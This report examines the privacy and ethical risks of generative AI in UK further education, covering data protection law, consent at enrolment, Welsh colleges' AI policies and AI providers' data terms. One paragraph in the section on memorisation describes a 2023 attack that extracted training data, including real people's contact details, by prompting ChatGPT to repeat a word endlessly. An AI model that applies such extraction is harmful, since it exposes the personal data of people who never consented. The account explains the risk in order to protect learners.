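# Ethical and data privacy risks of generative AI in further education, and what a reflective adoption process requires

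## Further education, generative AI and the law on learners' data

Further education (FE) is post-school education that is mainly vocational or for adults. It includes college courses in trades such as plumbing and childcare, apprenticeships, and adult classes in literacy, numeracy or English. Generative AI, such as ChatGPT or Microsoft Copilot, is software that produces text, images, audio or code on request by continuing patterns learned from large collections of data. Since ChatGPT came out in late 2022, FE teachers have begun using generative AI to plan lessons and draft feedback, and learners have begun using it for their own work.

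Much of what staff and learners type into generative AI tools is about real people. Examples include a learner's essay, a note about someone's dyslexia and an account of a shift in a care home. Data protection law regulates in fair detail what a college may do with this material, but it gives much less guidance on whether AI feedback is good, or fair to the person who receives it. Most of the evidence specific to further education comes from the United Kingdom and the European Union, and most of the UK evidence comes from England.

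### Who the learners are

England's official definition of further education, in the Department for Education's *Further education and skills statistics*, covers people who study at an FE college, with a training provider or in their local community, and employees who take an apprenticeship or another qualification at work. It excludes higher education, except for degrees within an apprenticeship. The statistics based on it mostly count adults aged 19 and over and generally omit 16- to 18-year-olds in college classrooms, so no single figure covers the whole sector.

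The Department for Education's *Further education and skills* (2025) reports 1,798,970 adult learners in England in 2024/25. Of these, 168,730 were studying English for speakers of other languages (ESOL), many of them migrants. Prospects' *Overview of the UK's further education sector*, a careers guide, reports 1.6 million students a year at England's 217 colleges. This figure overlaps with the first, but it includes teenagers and excludes people who train elsewhere. The guide also reports that 925,000 adults study or train at English colleges, 694,000 of them aged 25 or older. Colleges also train 152,000 apprentices.

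Additional needs are common among both young and adult learners. According to Prospects, 27% of 16- to 18-year-olds reported a learning difficulty or disability in 2024/25. Among adults in education and training, the share was 22.9% that year and 24.2% in the part-year figures for 2025/26 in the Department for Education's *Further education and skills* series.

One class may include a 17-year-old, whom English safeguarding guidance counts as a child, and a 50-year-old retraining after redundancy. A college cannot write one privacy notice at one reading level and assume that every learner has understood it or has a parent to ask.

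When apprentices use generative AI, they can also put people other than learners at risk. Apprentices are employees, and the evidence for their qualification comes largely from their job. A trainee care worker who writes up a shift will describe residents, perhaps their dementia or their medication, and an engineering apprentice may attach an employer's drawings. Putting these files into a chatbot could harm the employer or the residents, who may never have heard of the college. The residents have data protection rights, but a drawing of a gearbox contains no personal data and is protected instead by the apprentice's duty of confidence to the employer. Such cases are unlikely to be rare. *Generative AI in Further Education* (Jennings and Brett, 2025), a study for the Gatsby Foundation, reports that many FE learners already use AI both in their studies and in their jobs.

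### How many of them use AI

Jisc, which provides digital services to British colleges and universities, has the longest run of figures. Its *A decade of digital insights* summarises a 2025/26 survey of over 3,800 FE learners. Of these, 37% said they used AI in their learning, up from 24% a year earlier, and 46% said they used it for accessibility or productivity. Only 28% reported any training in using it appropriately and effectively.

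The 37% figure probably underestimates how many learners use AI at all. Jisc found that 44% of university students used AI in learning activities, but Stephenson and Armstrong (2026), in *New HEPI and Kortext Report*, found that 95% of 1,054 full-time undergraduates used it in some form. The wording must explain some of that gap, but hardly all of it, since 94% of the same undergraduates used generative AI to support assessed work, which most people would count as learning. The rest may come from differences in who answered and what they took "AI tools" to mean. A college that assumes a third of its learners use AI will probably underestimate the number by a wide margin.

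The size of the year's rise is a little uncertain too. The earlier figure comes from Jisc's *2024/25 UK further education learners digital experience insights survey findings*, which had 5,881 respondents from 16 organisations, about 6% of British providers. Six of the 16 contributed fewer than 100 responses each. A different mix of colleges could shift the result by a few points, though a 13-point rise looks too big to be explained by that alone.

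The latest figures for teachers are older. Jisc's *2024/25 UK further education teaching staff digital experience insights survey findings* reported that 59% used AI tools in their teaching and 44% had training in AI. The 763 respondents answered between October 2024 and June 2025, so current use is very likely higher.

Managers in further education (FE) report that their organisations have adopted AI faster than they have put controls on it. The Education and Training Foundation (ETF), the professional body for FE teaching and training, surveyed 193 leaders between autumn 2025 and spring 2026. In ETF's *AI Readiness Across FE and Skills*, 90% reported some AI activity in the past year, but only 17% thought their organisation was well prepared. While 73% had a policy or guidelines on students' use of AI, only 27% had a governance framework for it, and 19% had clear guidelines on which tasks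 people should do and which they could leave to AI. The sample was not random, and ETF suspects that it over-represents leaders with an interest in AI, in which case the share of all organisations with a governance framework is probably below 27%.

Evidence from elsewhere is harder to use. *Analysis of results from the Generative Artificial Intelligence Survey 2025*, from Ireland's qualifications agency, QQI, covers 1,229 staff and 1,005 learners but combines further, higher and English-language education. It ends with the familiar call for clear policies and training.

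### What happens to a prompt

A tutor who teaches English to adult migrants might have twenty essays to comment on, including one in which a learner writes about leaving Sudan. She pastes that essay into a chatbot and asks for simple feedback on grammar. The prompt is everything she gives the system: her request, the pasted essay and any file she uploads, including the learner's name if it is in the page header.

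Her browser encrypts the prompt and sends it to the AI provider's servers, which may be in another country. Encryption protects the text in transit, but the provider has to decrypt it to process it. The provider's software adds standing instructions and the earlier conversation, then passes it all to the model. The model breaks the text into fragments and computes a reply one fragment at a time.

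This step does not train the model. Its parameters, the numbers set by training, do not change, and another user who opens the same chatbot a minute later cannot retrieve the essay from it.

A tutor's conversation with a generative AI tool stays in her account history so that she can return to it, and the provider usually keeps its own logs for some period. Automated filters may scan the text for signs of abuse, and employees or contractors may read flagged conversations or a sample of others. The provider's copies may remain for a while after the tutor deletes the chat from her history.

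For some accounts, the provider may also use stored conversations to train later models. Training changes a model's parameters, and nobody has a reliable way to remove one essay's influence without retraining the model from scratch. Models can sometimes reproduce passages from their training data word for word. One essay among billions of documents is unlikely to be reproduced, but neither the tutor nor the learner can check whether it has been.

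Finally, the tutor copies the AI's reply into the learner's record. The college now holds new AI-generated information about the learner, which may be wrong.

Much of this depends on the type of account. A person opens a consumer account under the provider's public terms, while a college supplies an institutional account under a contract that limits what the provider may do with the data. The Department for Education's video course for teachers, *The safe and effective use of AI in education* (2025), warns that prompts may not be private and could be used to train the model, especially on free versions and personal accounts. Providers' terms differ by product and setting, and change often.

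### The rules on personal data

In the UK, the rules on learners' data come from the Data Protection Act 2018 and the UK General Data Protection Regulation (UK GDPR), which Britain carried over from EU law after Brexit. The EU has its own GDPR, with the same basic concepts.

Personal data is any information about an identified or identifiable living person. A learner's essay is still personal data after a tutor deletes the name if somebody could work out who wrote it. For example, an essay that mentions its writer is a nurse from Khartoum could identify the learner, because a class of twelve may have only one.

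The law gives extra protection to special category data, which includes personal information on health, disability, ethnicity and religion. A college must meet an additional legal condition before using it. A support plan that mentions epilepsy clearly contains such data, but a learner's essay about fleeing a civil war may well also reveal the writer's ethnicity or religion, even though the college did not ask about either.

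Responsibility for personal data depends on each party's role. The controller decides why and how to use the data, and the processor handles it on the controller's instructions. With an institutional account, the college is normally the controller and the AI company is its processor, under a contract that must set out what the company may do. No such contract covers the tutor's consumer account. If the public terms let the company train on conversations, the company is pursuing its own purpose and also becomes a controller. The college will normally still have to answer for the disclosure, because the tutor was doing the college's work.

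Every use of personal data needs a lawful basis. *The safe and effective use of AI in education* lists the possible bases as consent, contract, legal obligation, vital interests, public task and legitimate interest. A state-funded college can usually rely on public task for its teaching, because it exists to teach, but the use of data has to be necessary for that task. Reading and marking a learner's essay is plainly necessary. Sending the whole essay to an AI company is harder to defend if the tutor could have had the same help without doing so.

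Under purpose limitation, an organisation that collects data for one purpose may not later use it for an incompatible one. Learners hand in essays to have them marked. A company that uses those essays to improve a commercial product is using them for a different purpose, one the learner in the example would have no reason to expect.

Data minimisation means using no more personal data than the purpose requires. For example, a tutor who wants help explaining the past tense can paste two faulty sentences and change the place names. This is probably the easiest safeguard available, but the way chatbots work discourages it. In workshops run by Jennings and Brett, most college staff gave a customised version of ChatGPT short requests without context and got generic answers. The few who supplied details of staffing, finances and the make-up of their student body got more specific and usable answers.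 Those details were about colleges, not named people, but tutors asking about a single learner have the same incentive to disclose more, because they are likely to get better help.

Learners also have the right to a copy of their data, which the college must normally provide within a month. They can have mistakes corrected and, in some circumstances, have the data erased. Children have the same rights as adults. If the learner from Sudan asks for everything the college has about her, an administrator may be able to search the college's own accounts, but cannot search a tutor's private account and may not know that it exists. The college may refuse to erase work it has to keep, for instance as evidence for a qualification. If a provider has already trained a model on the essay, deleting the stored copy does not undo the training.

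A data protection impact assessment (DPIA) is a written analysis of the risks to people and the measures that reduce them. The law requires one before any use of personal data that is likely to put people at high risk. New technology combined with sensitive data or vulnerable people is a typical trigger. A college would need a DPIA for software that transcribes meetings about learners' disabilities, but not for letting staff use AI to draft lesson plans from a published syllabus without learner data. *The safe and effective use of AI in education* goes further than the law and advises completing a DPIA for every tool. That is a lot of paperwork for a small training provider, which probably explains why some education bodies pool the work, as Dutch ones did for Microsoft 365 Copilot.

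The same course teaches staff to keep personal data out of AI tools unless their data protection officer, the person who advises an organisation on these rules, has confirmed that it is safe. Entering personal data without that confirmation may be a data breach, which staff should report promptly. By that standard, the tutor with the twenty essays may need to report one.

### Why a signature is not enough

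Consent is usually a poor legal basis for using learners' data, even though asking permission seems respectful. It is valid only if the person gives it freely, knows what they are agreeing to, and can refuse or withdraw it without disadvantage. The GDPR's recitals, which explain how to read its articles, say that free consent is unlikely where there is a clear imbalance of power, particularly when the organisation is a public authority.

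Learners may not feel free to refuse consent, because the tutor who hands out the form also marks their work. A learner who refuses may have to do so in front of classmates, and may fear slower feedback or a reputation for being difficult. An adult with beginner's English may sign whatever the college gives her, particularly if she has spent years dealing with immigration officials. An apprentice may wonder whether their employer will hear about a refusal. Some of these learners would be happy to agree, but the college cannot tell which ones.

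Learners must also be able to withdraw consent as easily as they gave it, but withdrawal has little effect once a provider has trained a model on their text.

The government's course is rather imprecise about consent. It lists consent as a lawful basis without discussing whether a learner is free to refuse, and its summary tells colleges to have "a lawful basis or consent", as though consent were not itself a lawful basis. A hurried reader could conclude that a learner's signed consent is enough.

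Agreements at enrolment need the same care. In the course, Scott Hayden, head of teaching, learning and digital at Basingstoke College of Technology, explains that learners there agree to the college's AI policy when they enrol and take a module on it in their first week. Hayden presents the policy as a set of rules on conduct, and for that purpose the arrangement is sensible. Agreeing to the policy could not also count as consent to the use of personal data, because someone who wants a place at the college is unlikely to refuse.

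Consent can work where learners lose nothing by refusing. For example, a college might invite volunteers to try a practice chatbot and give everyone else an equally good exercise. For ordinary teaching, public task is the more honest legal basis, together with a clear explanation to learners, because it keeps the college responsible for the decision, whereas consent would shift some of that responsibility onto a 16-year-old. Copyright is a separate matter, for which the college may need the learner's permission.

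### What the law leaves open

A college could satisfy every rule above and still use AI badly, for example by using biased material. Models reproduce patterns in their training data. In the government's course, Peter Reeves of the Cavendish Education Group, which runs specialist schools, observes that much AI-made material reflects neurotypical minds and examples. This is a significant problem because more than a fifth of adult learners report a difficulty or disability.

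Chatbots also state false information as confidently as everything else. Data protection law requires records about people to be accurate, so it covers a false statement about a learner but not one about the safe rating of a cable, even though the latter could do more harm in a class of trainee electricians.

Jennings and Brett collected 136 interviews with students, who used AI informally but were wary of relying on it too much and wanted clearer guidance. A chatbot conducted the interviews, so students who avoid chatbots are presumably missing. Teachers who depend on AI risk losing the understanding of a learner that comes from reading the learner's work.

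Fairness depends partly on money. Jisc's *Staff perceptions of AI 2025* (2025) found that colleges' reliance on free versions of AI tools was creating inequity, and that staff felt a tension between instructions to use AI professionally and limits on what students may do with it. Access to equipment is also uneven. In Jisc's 2025/26 learner survey, 61% of Black learners in FE had difficulties with devices, compared with 39% of white learners.

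Learners also hold the copyright in what they write or make, even when it contains no personal data, so pasting their work into a chatbot may infringe their rights. Copyright law only partly settles who should benefit when a company uses such work to improve its product.

### Reflective adoption

Reflective adoption means deciding whether and how to use a tool by stating its purpose, examining the risks beforehand, involving those affected, checking the results and being ready to stop using it. By this definition, a college that carefully examines a marking tool and rejects it has still practised reflective adoption.

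For the tutor with the essays, the purpose might be to return comments within two days instead of ten. She and the college would first decide which account to use and how much of each essay the tool needs. They would tell the learners and ask for their views, including those of learners who would rather wait for her own comments. For the first few weeks, she would write some of the feedback herself and compare it with the tool's. They would also agree in advance what would end the trial, such as corrections that confuse beginners, because people will be reluctant to look for reasons to stop once the tool has saved her a term of evening work.

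Adoption is usually less deliberate. In the foreword to ETF's report, Stuart Rimmer, a former college chief executive, describes a provider where staff had begun drafting lesson materials and assessment questions with ChatGPT, Copilot and Grammarly, and other providers where a curriculum area was informally trying out AI marking. Rimmer finds nothing improper in this, and much of it was conscientious. But nobody had made a decision about it, senior leaders were not always aware of it, and it was unclear what data staff were entering.

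Providers may also take too much care. ETF cites commentary from Ofsted, the English education inspectorate, that failing to engage with AI at all may be a key strategic risk for providers. Reflection also takes staff time, and close to 80% of the leaders in ETF's survey disagreed that current funding enables innovation in AI. A process that only a large college can afford will not help a training provider with a dozen employees. These are good reasons to match the effort to the risk, with an afternoon's thought for a quiz generator and a full DPIA for anything that uses disability records. They are weaker reasons to put off a decision about AI, because staff and learners will carry on using whatever accounts they already have.

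## Unclear rules and unapproved tools in twelve Welsh colleges

Estyn, the education inspectorate for Wales, has examined what happens when staff and learners adopt AI before their college has settled the rules. *Exploring the Potential*, published in spring 2026, covers all 12 Welsh FE colleges, which inspectors visited in autumn 2025. At each college, they met leaders, teachers and support staff, held two forums with learners, and examined documents, platforms and AI tools. About 300 learners took part, or 12 to 13 per forum.

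Because Estyn visited every college, its findings do not depend on which ones volunteered. But 300 people are a tiny share of Welsh college learners, who numbered 127,530 in 2024/25, the academic year before the visits, according to Medr's official statistics, *Further education, apprenticeships and community learning, August 2024 to July 2025* (2026). Estyn does not explain how it or the colleges chose the learners, and it reports that "many" or "a few" held a view, without percentages. The study shows that teachers contradict each other and that this frightens some learners, but not how many. Some learners probably also kept quiet about breaking rules because an inspector and their classmates were listening.

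Estyn names each of the 12 colleges in a short "spotlight" on its promising work, but identifies none of them when it describes problems. Readers therefore cannot tell whether a college with a praised policy was also one where learners were afraid to use AI. The spotlights are weak evidence that any policy worked, because the inspectors did not compare learners' behaviour before and after a policy took effect. Estyn discloses that the report's author used generative AI in Estyn's own secure cloud to help synthesise the evidence, and then reviewed the results.

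### Mixed messages

Staff and learners mentioned 41 different AI tools during the visits, including approved ones. Many colleges had chosen preferred platforms to protect data and safeguard learners, but learners often used other tools they already knew. Learners were not always sure which tools were acceptable, particularly where the AI was less visible. Jisc's *Learner Guidance for FE* lists Snapchat, Grammarly, Canva and Quizlet among the familiar apps through which learners use AI. A learner who has used Grammarly to correct spelling since school may not connect it with the college's AI rules.

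Most colleges had policies or guidelines, but in many cases learners recalled hearing about AI mainly at induction, and colleges did not routinely return to the subject. A learner may hear the rules months before the first assignment they apply to.

Some teachers encouraged AI and gave clear guidance, while others told learners that it was off limits. In a number of colleges, learners also heard warnings about penalties and about AI detectors, which estimate whether AI wrote a text. One learner worried that their own writing looked AI-generated and told inspectors, "I have to double check everything". Others were afraid to use AI on the personal statements in their university applications. Awarding bodies, the organisations that set vocational qualifications, added to the confusion by issuing differing guidance. Very few learners were disqualified, but those cases did disproportionate damage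 to confidence.

Some learners avoided AI altogether, even where they thought it could help them, because they feared being seen as cheating. SQA's *AI learner experiences and attitudes*, a 2025 survey of school and college learners by the Scottish exam body, found that 62% were likely to avoid AI for the same reason. This disadvantages the learners who take rules most seriously, some of whom could lose valuable support. A neurodiverse learner told Estyn that AI helped them "develop strategies to keep up".

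Another learner complained that staff forbid AI "but then use it themselves to mark our work". Coleg Gwent had tried AI marking on mock exams. Teachers can fairly reply that this is not hypocrisy, because only the learner's essay has to show what its writer can do. But the learner may still reasonably want to know which tool received the essay, who checked the mark and why nobody mentioned it. Colleges also disagree about whether staff should use AI for marking at all. Grŵp Llandrillo Menai's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy* (2025), which covers a group of colleges in north Wales, does not allow staff to mark learners' work with generative AI.

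Rules on AI use can reasonably differ between assignments. Coleg Cambria's *AI Learner Guidelines* (2026) tell learners to check with their tutor whether they may use AI for a piece of work, because the answer varies by subject and module. This works as long as two tutors would give the same answer about the same assignment.

### Tools the college does not know about

A college has to know a tool is in use before it can complete a data protection impact assessment, sign a contract with the provider, decide how long to keep conversations and close accounts when people leave. If a tutor pastes a learner's essay into an unapproved tool, the college may find out only from a complaint or a leak.

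Businesses call this shadow AI. *Shadow AI* (2026), a briefing by the law firm CMS, defines it as employees' use of AI tools without their employer's knowledge, approval or oversight. It cites an October 2025 Microsoft survey in which 71% of UK employees had used unapproved consumer AI tools at work. Microsoft has a commercial interest in this finding because it sells approved tools, and the figure is not specific to education, but college staff are probably not very different.

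Learners' own use is different in law. When a learner chooses to put their own essay into their own account, the college is not normally the controller. It takes on more responsibility if a tutor tells the class to use that tool. Learners' prompts can also include information about other people. According to Medr, the most common apprenticeships in Wales are in health and social care, so it is fairly typical for a Welsh apprentice to have notes about care-home residents.

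Mixed messages probably make the privacy problem worse. A learner who believes they could lose their qualification for using AI is unlikely to ask a tutor whether an app is safe, so the college misses its easiest way of finding out what people use.

Leaders at Grŵp Llandrillo Menai also visit classes, on what Estyn calls "learning walks", to see how staff and learners use AI. Coleg Cambria requires learners who use AI as a source to name the tool and date, and to hand in a copy of their prompts and the output. This shows tutors which tools are in use, but it also copies into the college's records any personal data that the learner should have left out. The guide also forbids unauthorised AI agents (software that acts for its user) on any college system. An agent logged in as a learner could read everything that learner can read.

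Grŵp Llandrillo Menai keeps a list of supported tools but lets staff use others for college purposes if they first assess the tools themselves. This avoids a long queue for approval, but a plumbing tutor is poorly placed to judge a provider's data terms. To limit the risk, the policy bans personal details from all prompts and requires staff to check that the group supports a tool before they introduce it to learners. Welsh Government's *Generative artificial intelligence in education*, guidance written for schools, is stricter and calls for a DPIA before a school uses any generative AI product.

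### Licensed tools for staff, free ones for learners

In several colleges, learners relied on free or limited versions of AI tools that differed from those staff used. Free versions often restrict how much a person can do, and their terms may let the provider train AI on users' conversations. A learner who cannot pay may therefore get worse help and weaker privacy than their tutor.

Medr reports that Welsh learners in FE, apprenticeships and community learning are more likely to live in deprived neighbourhoods, and that one in six has a learning difficulty or disability, the highest share since the series began. Colleges already support learners who lack devices or internet access, but nobody in Estyn's meetings explicitly discussed AI as part of that support.

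Access also differs between learners. If an assignment allows AI to help with drafting, a learner with a £20 monthly subscription may hand in better work than a classmate who has used up a free allowance. A college's duty to supply the tool grows as it permits more AI in assessed work.

Coleg Cambria gives learners Google's Gemini through their college accounts and tells them their inputs do not train the model. This narrows both gaps, because every learner has at least one capable tool under terms the college has agreed to. Learners must still keep personal information out of Gemini, and they will come across other AI tools at the college, such as Brisk.

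Money is the obvious obstacle to licensing AI tools for everyone. Leaders told inspectors that licensing arrangements varied widely, and a few colleges were exploring joint purchasing. Grŵp Llandrillo Menai promises learners the AI tools they need, but only "within the limits of available resources and technology". A college that cannot afford licences for everyone could at least run AI-assisted assessments in class, on its own machines.

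### Bridgend's six levels

Bridgend College deals with the mixed messages by giving each assessment a level of permitted AI use. *Adventuring with AI* (Dunford, 2026) explains the scale, which Dunford developed at the college from an earlier one by Perkins, Furze, Roe and MacVaugh.

| Level | What the learner may use AI for |
|---|---|
| 1. No AI | Nothing |
| 2. Planner | Ideas and suggested headings, with all the writing left to the learner |
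| 3. Spotter | Pointing out errors, which the learner then corrects |
| 4. Editor | Correcting spelling, punctuation and grammar, without adding content |
| 5. Drafter | Helping to draft sections and improve the writing |
| 6. Collaborator | Working as a full partner on a task judged partly by industry standards |

A teacher chooses the level based on what the assessment has to prove. A test of basic knowledge might sit at level 1, while the design of a prototype app might sit at level 6.

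In the first year, 75% of students said the scale made it "very clear" how much AI they could use. Dunford also reports less anxiety about assignments and no suspected malpractice. These results come from one Higher National Diploma, a higher education course taught at the college, and Dunford both leads the course and invented the scale. The absence of suspected malpractice is also hard to interpret, because fewer uses of AI count as malpractice when the scale permits more of them, and a student who goes one level too far may go undetected.

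That last difficulty is central to the academic case against such scales. In *Talk is cheap*, Corbin, Dawson and Liu argue that the scales communicate rules without redesigning the assessment, so they work only if students understand the rules and choose to obey them. In notes on the paper, Carrigan (2026) lists traffic-light systems, AI assessment scales and student declarations as approaches that depend on such compliance. At Bridgend, the objection applies most clearly to the middle levels, because the same software can often either point out an error or correct it, and a marker cannot tell from the finished essay which it did. The objection applies less to level 1 when the work is a practical task or an in-class discussion, because the setting limits what a learner can do. In *Beyond Scales*, Furze (2026) describes how the thinking behind the original scale has developed since 2023.

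Still, stating a level is better than leaving the rule unclear, even if some learners break it, because it helps those who are afraid of cheating by accident. However, the levels do not cover privacy. A learner at level 3, "Spotter", may have to paste a whole draft into a tool to find its errors, but the level includes no guidance on which tool to use or what to remove first.

### Consent on enrolment day

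Coleg Sir Gâr and Coleg Ceredigion, which work together in west Wales, use a similar scale in a programme called Think Smart Learn Smart. Learners complete online modules with examples and assessment scenarios and sign declarations, and assignment briefs state the permitted AI use. Putting the rule in each brief is probably the best part of the design, since learners see it when they need it. Jisc's *FE Community Meetup* (2025) reports that over 90% of learners in the pilot said the scale helped them understand how to use AI appropriately. This early feedback measured how well learners felt they understood the rules, not whether they followed them. According to SDF's *College Wins UK Gold for its AI Professional Learning Programme*, nearly 1,700 students have completed AI training that the colleges adapted from a staff course.

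The programme also includes "AI consent at enrolment", but Estyn does not give the wording. At the Jisc meeting where the college presented its pilot, members from various colleges described consent forms that set out expectations for ethical and responsible use. If the Welsh form is similar, it is an agreement about conduct, so calling it "consent" is confusing.

If the form is meant to authorise the use of learners' personal data in AI tools, it is very unlikely to be valid. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, warns in *When is consent appropriate?* against relying on consent when an organisation makes it a condition of service, holds power over the person, or would use the data anyway. Enrolment may involve all three. If a learner refused and the college would still use the data on the basis of its public task, the ICO considers asking for consent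 misleading and inherently unfair.

Consent at enrolment can hardly be informed either. The ICO's *What is valid consent?* requires a request to cover every purpose and type of processing, and to be separate from other terms. Neither the learner nor the college knows in September which tools a tutor will want to use in March, and the ICO rules out "evolving" consent that expands to cover new uses. Coleg Sir Gâr and Coleg Ceredigion's *Privacy Notice for Learners* (2025), which covers the years to 2028, lists Microsoft and Google among the recipients of data but does not mention AI. A learner could not tell from it whether their essay might be entered into a chatbot. The colleges promise to notify learners of new uses, but they would still need to obtain consent separately if they relied on it.

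A valid request would have to wait until the college could name a particular, optional tool.

### A ban, open use or a choice

The case for a ban is strongest where a qualification certifies unaided skill. *AI in assessments*, guidance for students from the awarding body Eduqas, forbids AI in any timetabled exam, and few people would object. A wider ban would replace contradictory instructions with one rule. If learners obeyed it, it would also keep their essays off AI companies' servers and stop paid subscriptions from affecting marks. Some learners share the misgivings behind such a ban. One told Estyn that AI "can make you lazy", and another that it "steals from artists".

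A college cannot enforce a ban on AI in work done at home, particularly when AI is built into ordinary writing software. Learners who comply lose a useful study aid, while the rest keep using it through private accounts and have good reason to hide it.

Gower College Swansea's draft policy encourages staff and learners to experiment with AI within ethical limits and treats it as a learning aid. Learners across Wales described AI as something like a tutor when they study alone, and many will need to use it at work. An open policy also makes it easier for a college to learn which tools people have chosen. But it does not protect the privacy of a care-home resident described in an apprentice's notes, and AI-assisted coursework cannot show that a trainee electrician can size a cable without help.

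The learners in the forums strongly preferred clarity, choice and transparency to either blanket bans or compulsory use. "It should be optional," one said. Choice includes the freedom to refuse, which matters to an art student who objects to image generators on principle. That freedom is hard to provide because a learner who declines help on a level 5 assignment competes with classmates who accept it. Good unaided work would have to be able to meet the marking criteria.

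Choice about using AI must also be limited when an assessment has to prove what a learner can do alone. Supervising these assessments is more reliable than prohibiting AI in writing. For other work, the assignment brief could state how much AI is allowed, which tool the college supplies, what to leave out of the prompt and how to do the work without AI.

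## What AI developers do with what staff and learners type in

What an AI company may do with a learner's essay depends largely on whether the tutor used a personal or an institutional account. OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Anthropic all offer both versions of their assistants. The two may look almost identical on screen, but their terms differ a great deal.

### Personal accounts

By default, OpenAI may train its models on conversations in personal ChatGPT accounts. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* (version of 13 March 2026) explains that users can opt out, but only for new conversations. If a tutor opts out in March, the opt-out does not cover essays she pasted in before Christmas. OpenAI takes steps to reduce the personal information in its training data, but does not promise to remove all of it.

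The table below compares the defaults for personal accounts. The ChatGPT row follows OpenAI's description of its consumer services as of October 2026. The other rows come from *AI Privacy Audit February 2026* (2026) on the anonymous blog Intelligibberish, so a college should check them against the companies' current terms.

| Assistant | Training on conversations | Retention | Human review |
|---|---|---|---|
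| ChatGPT | Yes, unless the user opts out | Until the user deletes the chat, then up to 30 days, with exceptions | Yes, for listed purposes |
| Gemini (Google) | Yes | 18 months, adjustable | Yes, with retention of up to three years |
| Copilot (Microsoft) | Varies by plan | Varies | None on enterprise plans |
| Claude (Anthropic) | Yes, since September 2025 | 30 days, or five years if training is on | Limited |

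The blog gives ChatGPT's retention period as 30 days, which is misleading because the 30 days begin only when the user deletes the chat. Claude's 30-day period probably works the same way.

Anthropic did not normally train on consumer conversations until 2025. It then asked existing users whether to allow it, in a window where the training switch was already on. Anyone who clicked "Accept" without reading agreed to training and to a five-year retention period.

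OpenAI may keep a conversation after a user deletes it, either for security or legal reasons or because it has already de-identified the text and separated it from the account. De-identification may not disguise the nurse from Khartoum, because the details that identify her are in her story.

ChatGPT's temporary chats do not appear in the user's history, and OpenAI does not use them for training, although it may keep a copy for up to 30 days for safety purposes. This is the least bad setting for a tutor who has only a personal account, but a temporary chat becomes an ordinary one if she saves it.

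Some of OpenAI's staff and contractors may read conversations to investigate abuse or security incidents, help users who ask for support, or handle legal matters. They may also read them to improve the company's models, unless the user has opted out. OpenAI asks people not to enter sensitive information they "would not want reviewed or used". A tutor can hardly make that decision for a learner whose information she enters.

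ConductAtlas, which tracks changes to companies' terms, reports that OpenAI's US privacy policy of 10 September 2026 allows personalised advertising on the Free and Go plans. OpenAI says it does not share conversations with advertisers. Under the same policy, OpenAI uploads address-book details when a user connects their contacts, including details of people who have never used ChatGPT. British users come under a separate policy, so their treatment may differ.

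Age limits also matter in a college that teaches 16-year-olds. In 2025, OpenAI accepted users from the age of 13 but required a parent's permission for those under 18. Google also let teenagers use Gemini. Anthropic restricted personal Claude accounts to adults, so a tutor who told 17-year-olds to try Claude at home would have been asking them to break Anthropic's terms.

### Accounts that a college supplies

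OpenAI does not train on conversations in ChatGPT Edu, its version for educational institutions, unless the institution agrees. OpenAI promises the same for ChatGPT for Teachers in *Business data privacy, security, and compliance*. Google has made a similar commitment for its education accounts, and Anthropic's 2025 change did not apply to Claude for Education. Because OpenAI lets some organisations choose to share their data, a college should know which of its administrators could switch sharing on.

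With these accounts, learners have less privacy from the college itself. OpenAI's *Data access for your managed ChatGPT account* says that an organisation's administrators may access, manage and retain what people enter. According to ConductAtlas, OpenAI widened these powers in its enterprise terms on 28 May 2026. Previously, only users could view their own conversations, but administrators can now view, export and delete them, and decide how long to keep them.

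This makes it easier for a college to answer a learner's request for their data, or to investigate a safeguarding concern. But a learner who asks the college's chatbot about a pregnancy or a visa problem may not realise that the college can read the conversation. The college should decide who may read conversations and for what reasons, and tell learners, before it hands out accounts.

The college may also have to set a retention period itself. According to OpenAI's customer training site, updated in May 2026, its business workspaces save chats indefinitely unless users delete them. Owners of ChatGPT Enterprise workspaces can set a limit of 90 days or more. A college with similar settings that never set a limit could build up years of conversations about learners who have left.

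### How training data can come back out

If a passage is distinctive or appears many times in the training data, a model may learn to predict it almost word for word. Researchers call this memorisation. Someone who finds the right prompt can then extract the passage without access to the original document.

In 2023, researchers from Google DeepMind and several universities extracted training data from ChatGPT by asking it to repeat one word forever. After a while the model stopped repeating the word and produced passages from its training data, some with real people's contact details. The researchers recovered more than 10,000 distinct passages for about $200.

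*Major AI Firms Pledge Data Protection Changes Following ICO Push* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the ICO has noted growing evidence that people can extract training data. This data may include email signatures, passwords and API keys, the codes that let one program use another. These examples come from the web, where the same text may appear on many pages. A support plan that six teachers each paste in every month is probably at greater risk than an essay pasted in once, though the risk is still small.

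Developers can filter a model's replies to block personal details, but the ICO does not count this as deletion. According to the law firm A&O Shearman, the ICO's view is that the data is still in the model. The ICO also accepted that machine unlearning, the removal of data from a trained model, had not yet proved feasible in practice, according to *ICO Publishes Outcomes of GenAI Consultation* (2025), a summary by the law firm Skadden. The only dependable protection is to keep the text out of training.

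### Leaks, shared links and a court order

Stored conversations can also leak even if they are never used to train a model, and this is probably the more immediate danger. In March 2023, a software fault let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other people's conversations and exposed some subscribers' payment details. In the summer of 2025, thousands of ChatGPT conversations appeared in Google searches because users had shared them by link and ticked a box that made the links discoverable. A tutor who shared a chat with a colleague in this way could have made a learner's essay public. OpenAI soon withdrew the option.

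A court can also override a developer's promise to delete data. *The New York Times* and other publishers were suing OpenAI for training on their articles and wanted evidence that ChatGPT reproduced them. In May 2025, Ona Wang, a magistrate judge in New York, ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT's output, even if a user had asked for its deletion or a privacy law required it.

The order covered the Free, Plus, Pro and Team plans, as well as software developers who used OpenAI's models through its API, unless they had an agreement that OpenAI would retain nothing. It did not cover ChatGPT Enterprise or ChatGPT Edu. Team was a paid plan for small organisations, and OpenAI did not train on its conversations by default, but a small training provider using it could still have had its deleted chats preserved.

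OpenAI's duty to preserve new conversations ended on 26 September 2025, and the court formally lifted the order in October. OpenAI still had to keep the material it had already preserved. In November the judge ordered it to give the publishers' side 20 million de-identified consumer conversations, and a more senior judge upheld that decision in January 2026. In a mid-2026 version of its page on training, OpenAI still warned that recent legal developments might affect how long some services retained data.

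### Italy's block and fine

At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, cited that month's fault when it ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data. It also objected that OpenAI had no evident legal basis for training on personal data and did not check users' ages. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy, then restored it about four weeks later with clearer explanations, a way for users to object to training on their data, and a question about age.

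In December 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million. OpenAI appealed, and the Court of Rome annulled the fine in March 2026, so a college should not cite it as proof that using ChatGPT is unlawful. The block had more lasting effects than the fine, because within weeks it led OpenAI to give users more control.

### The UK regulator's ten developers

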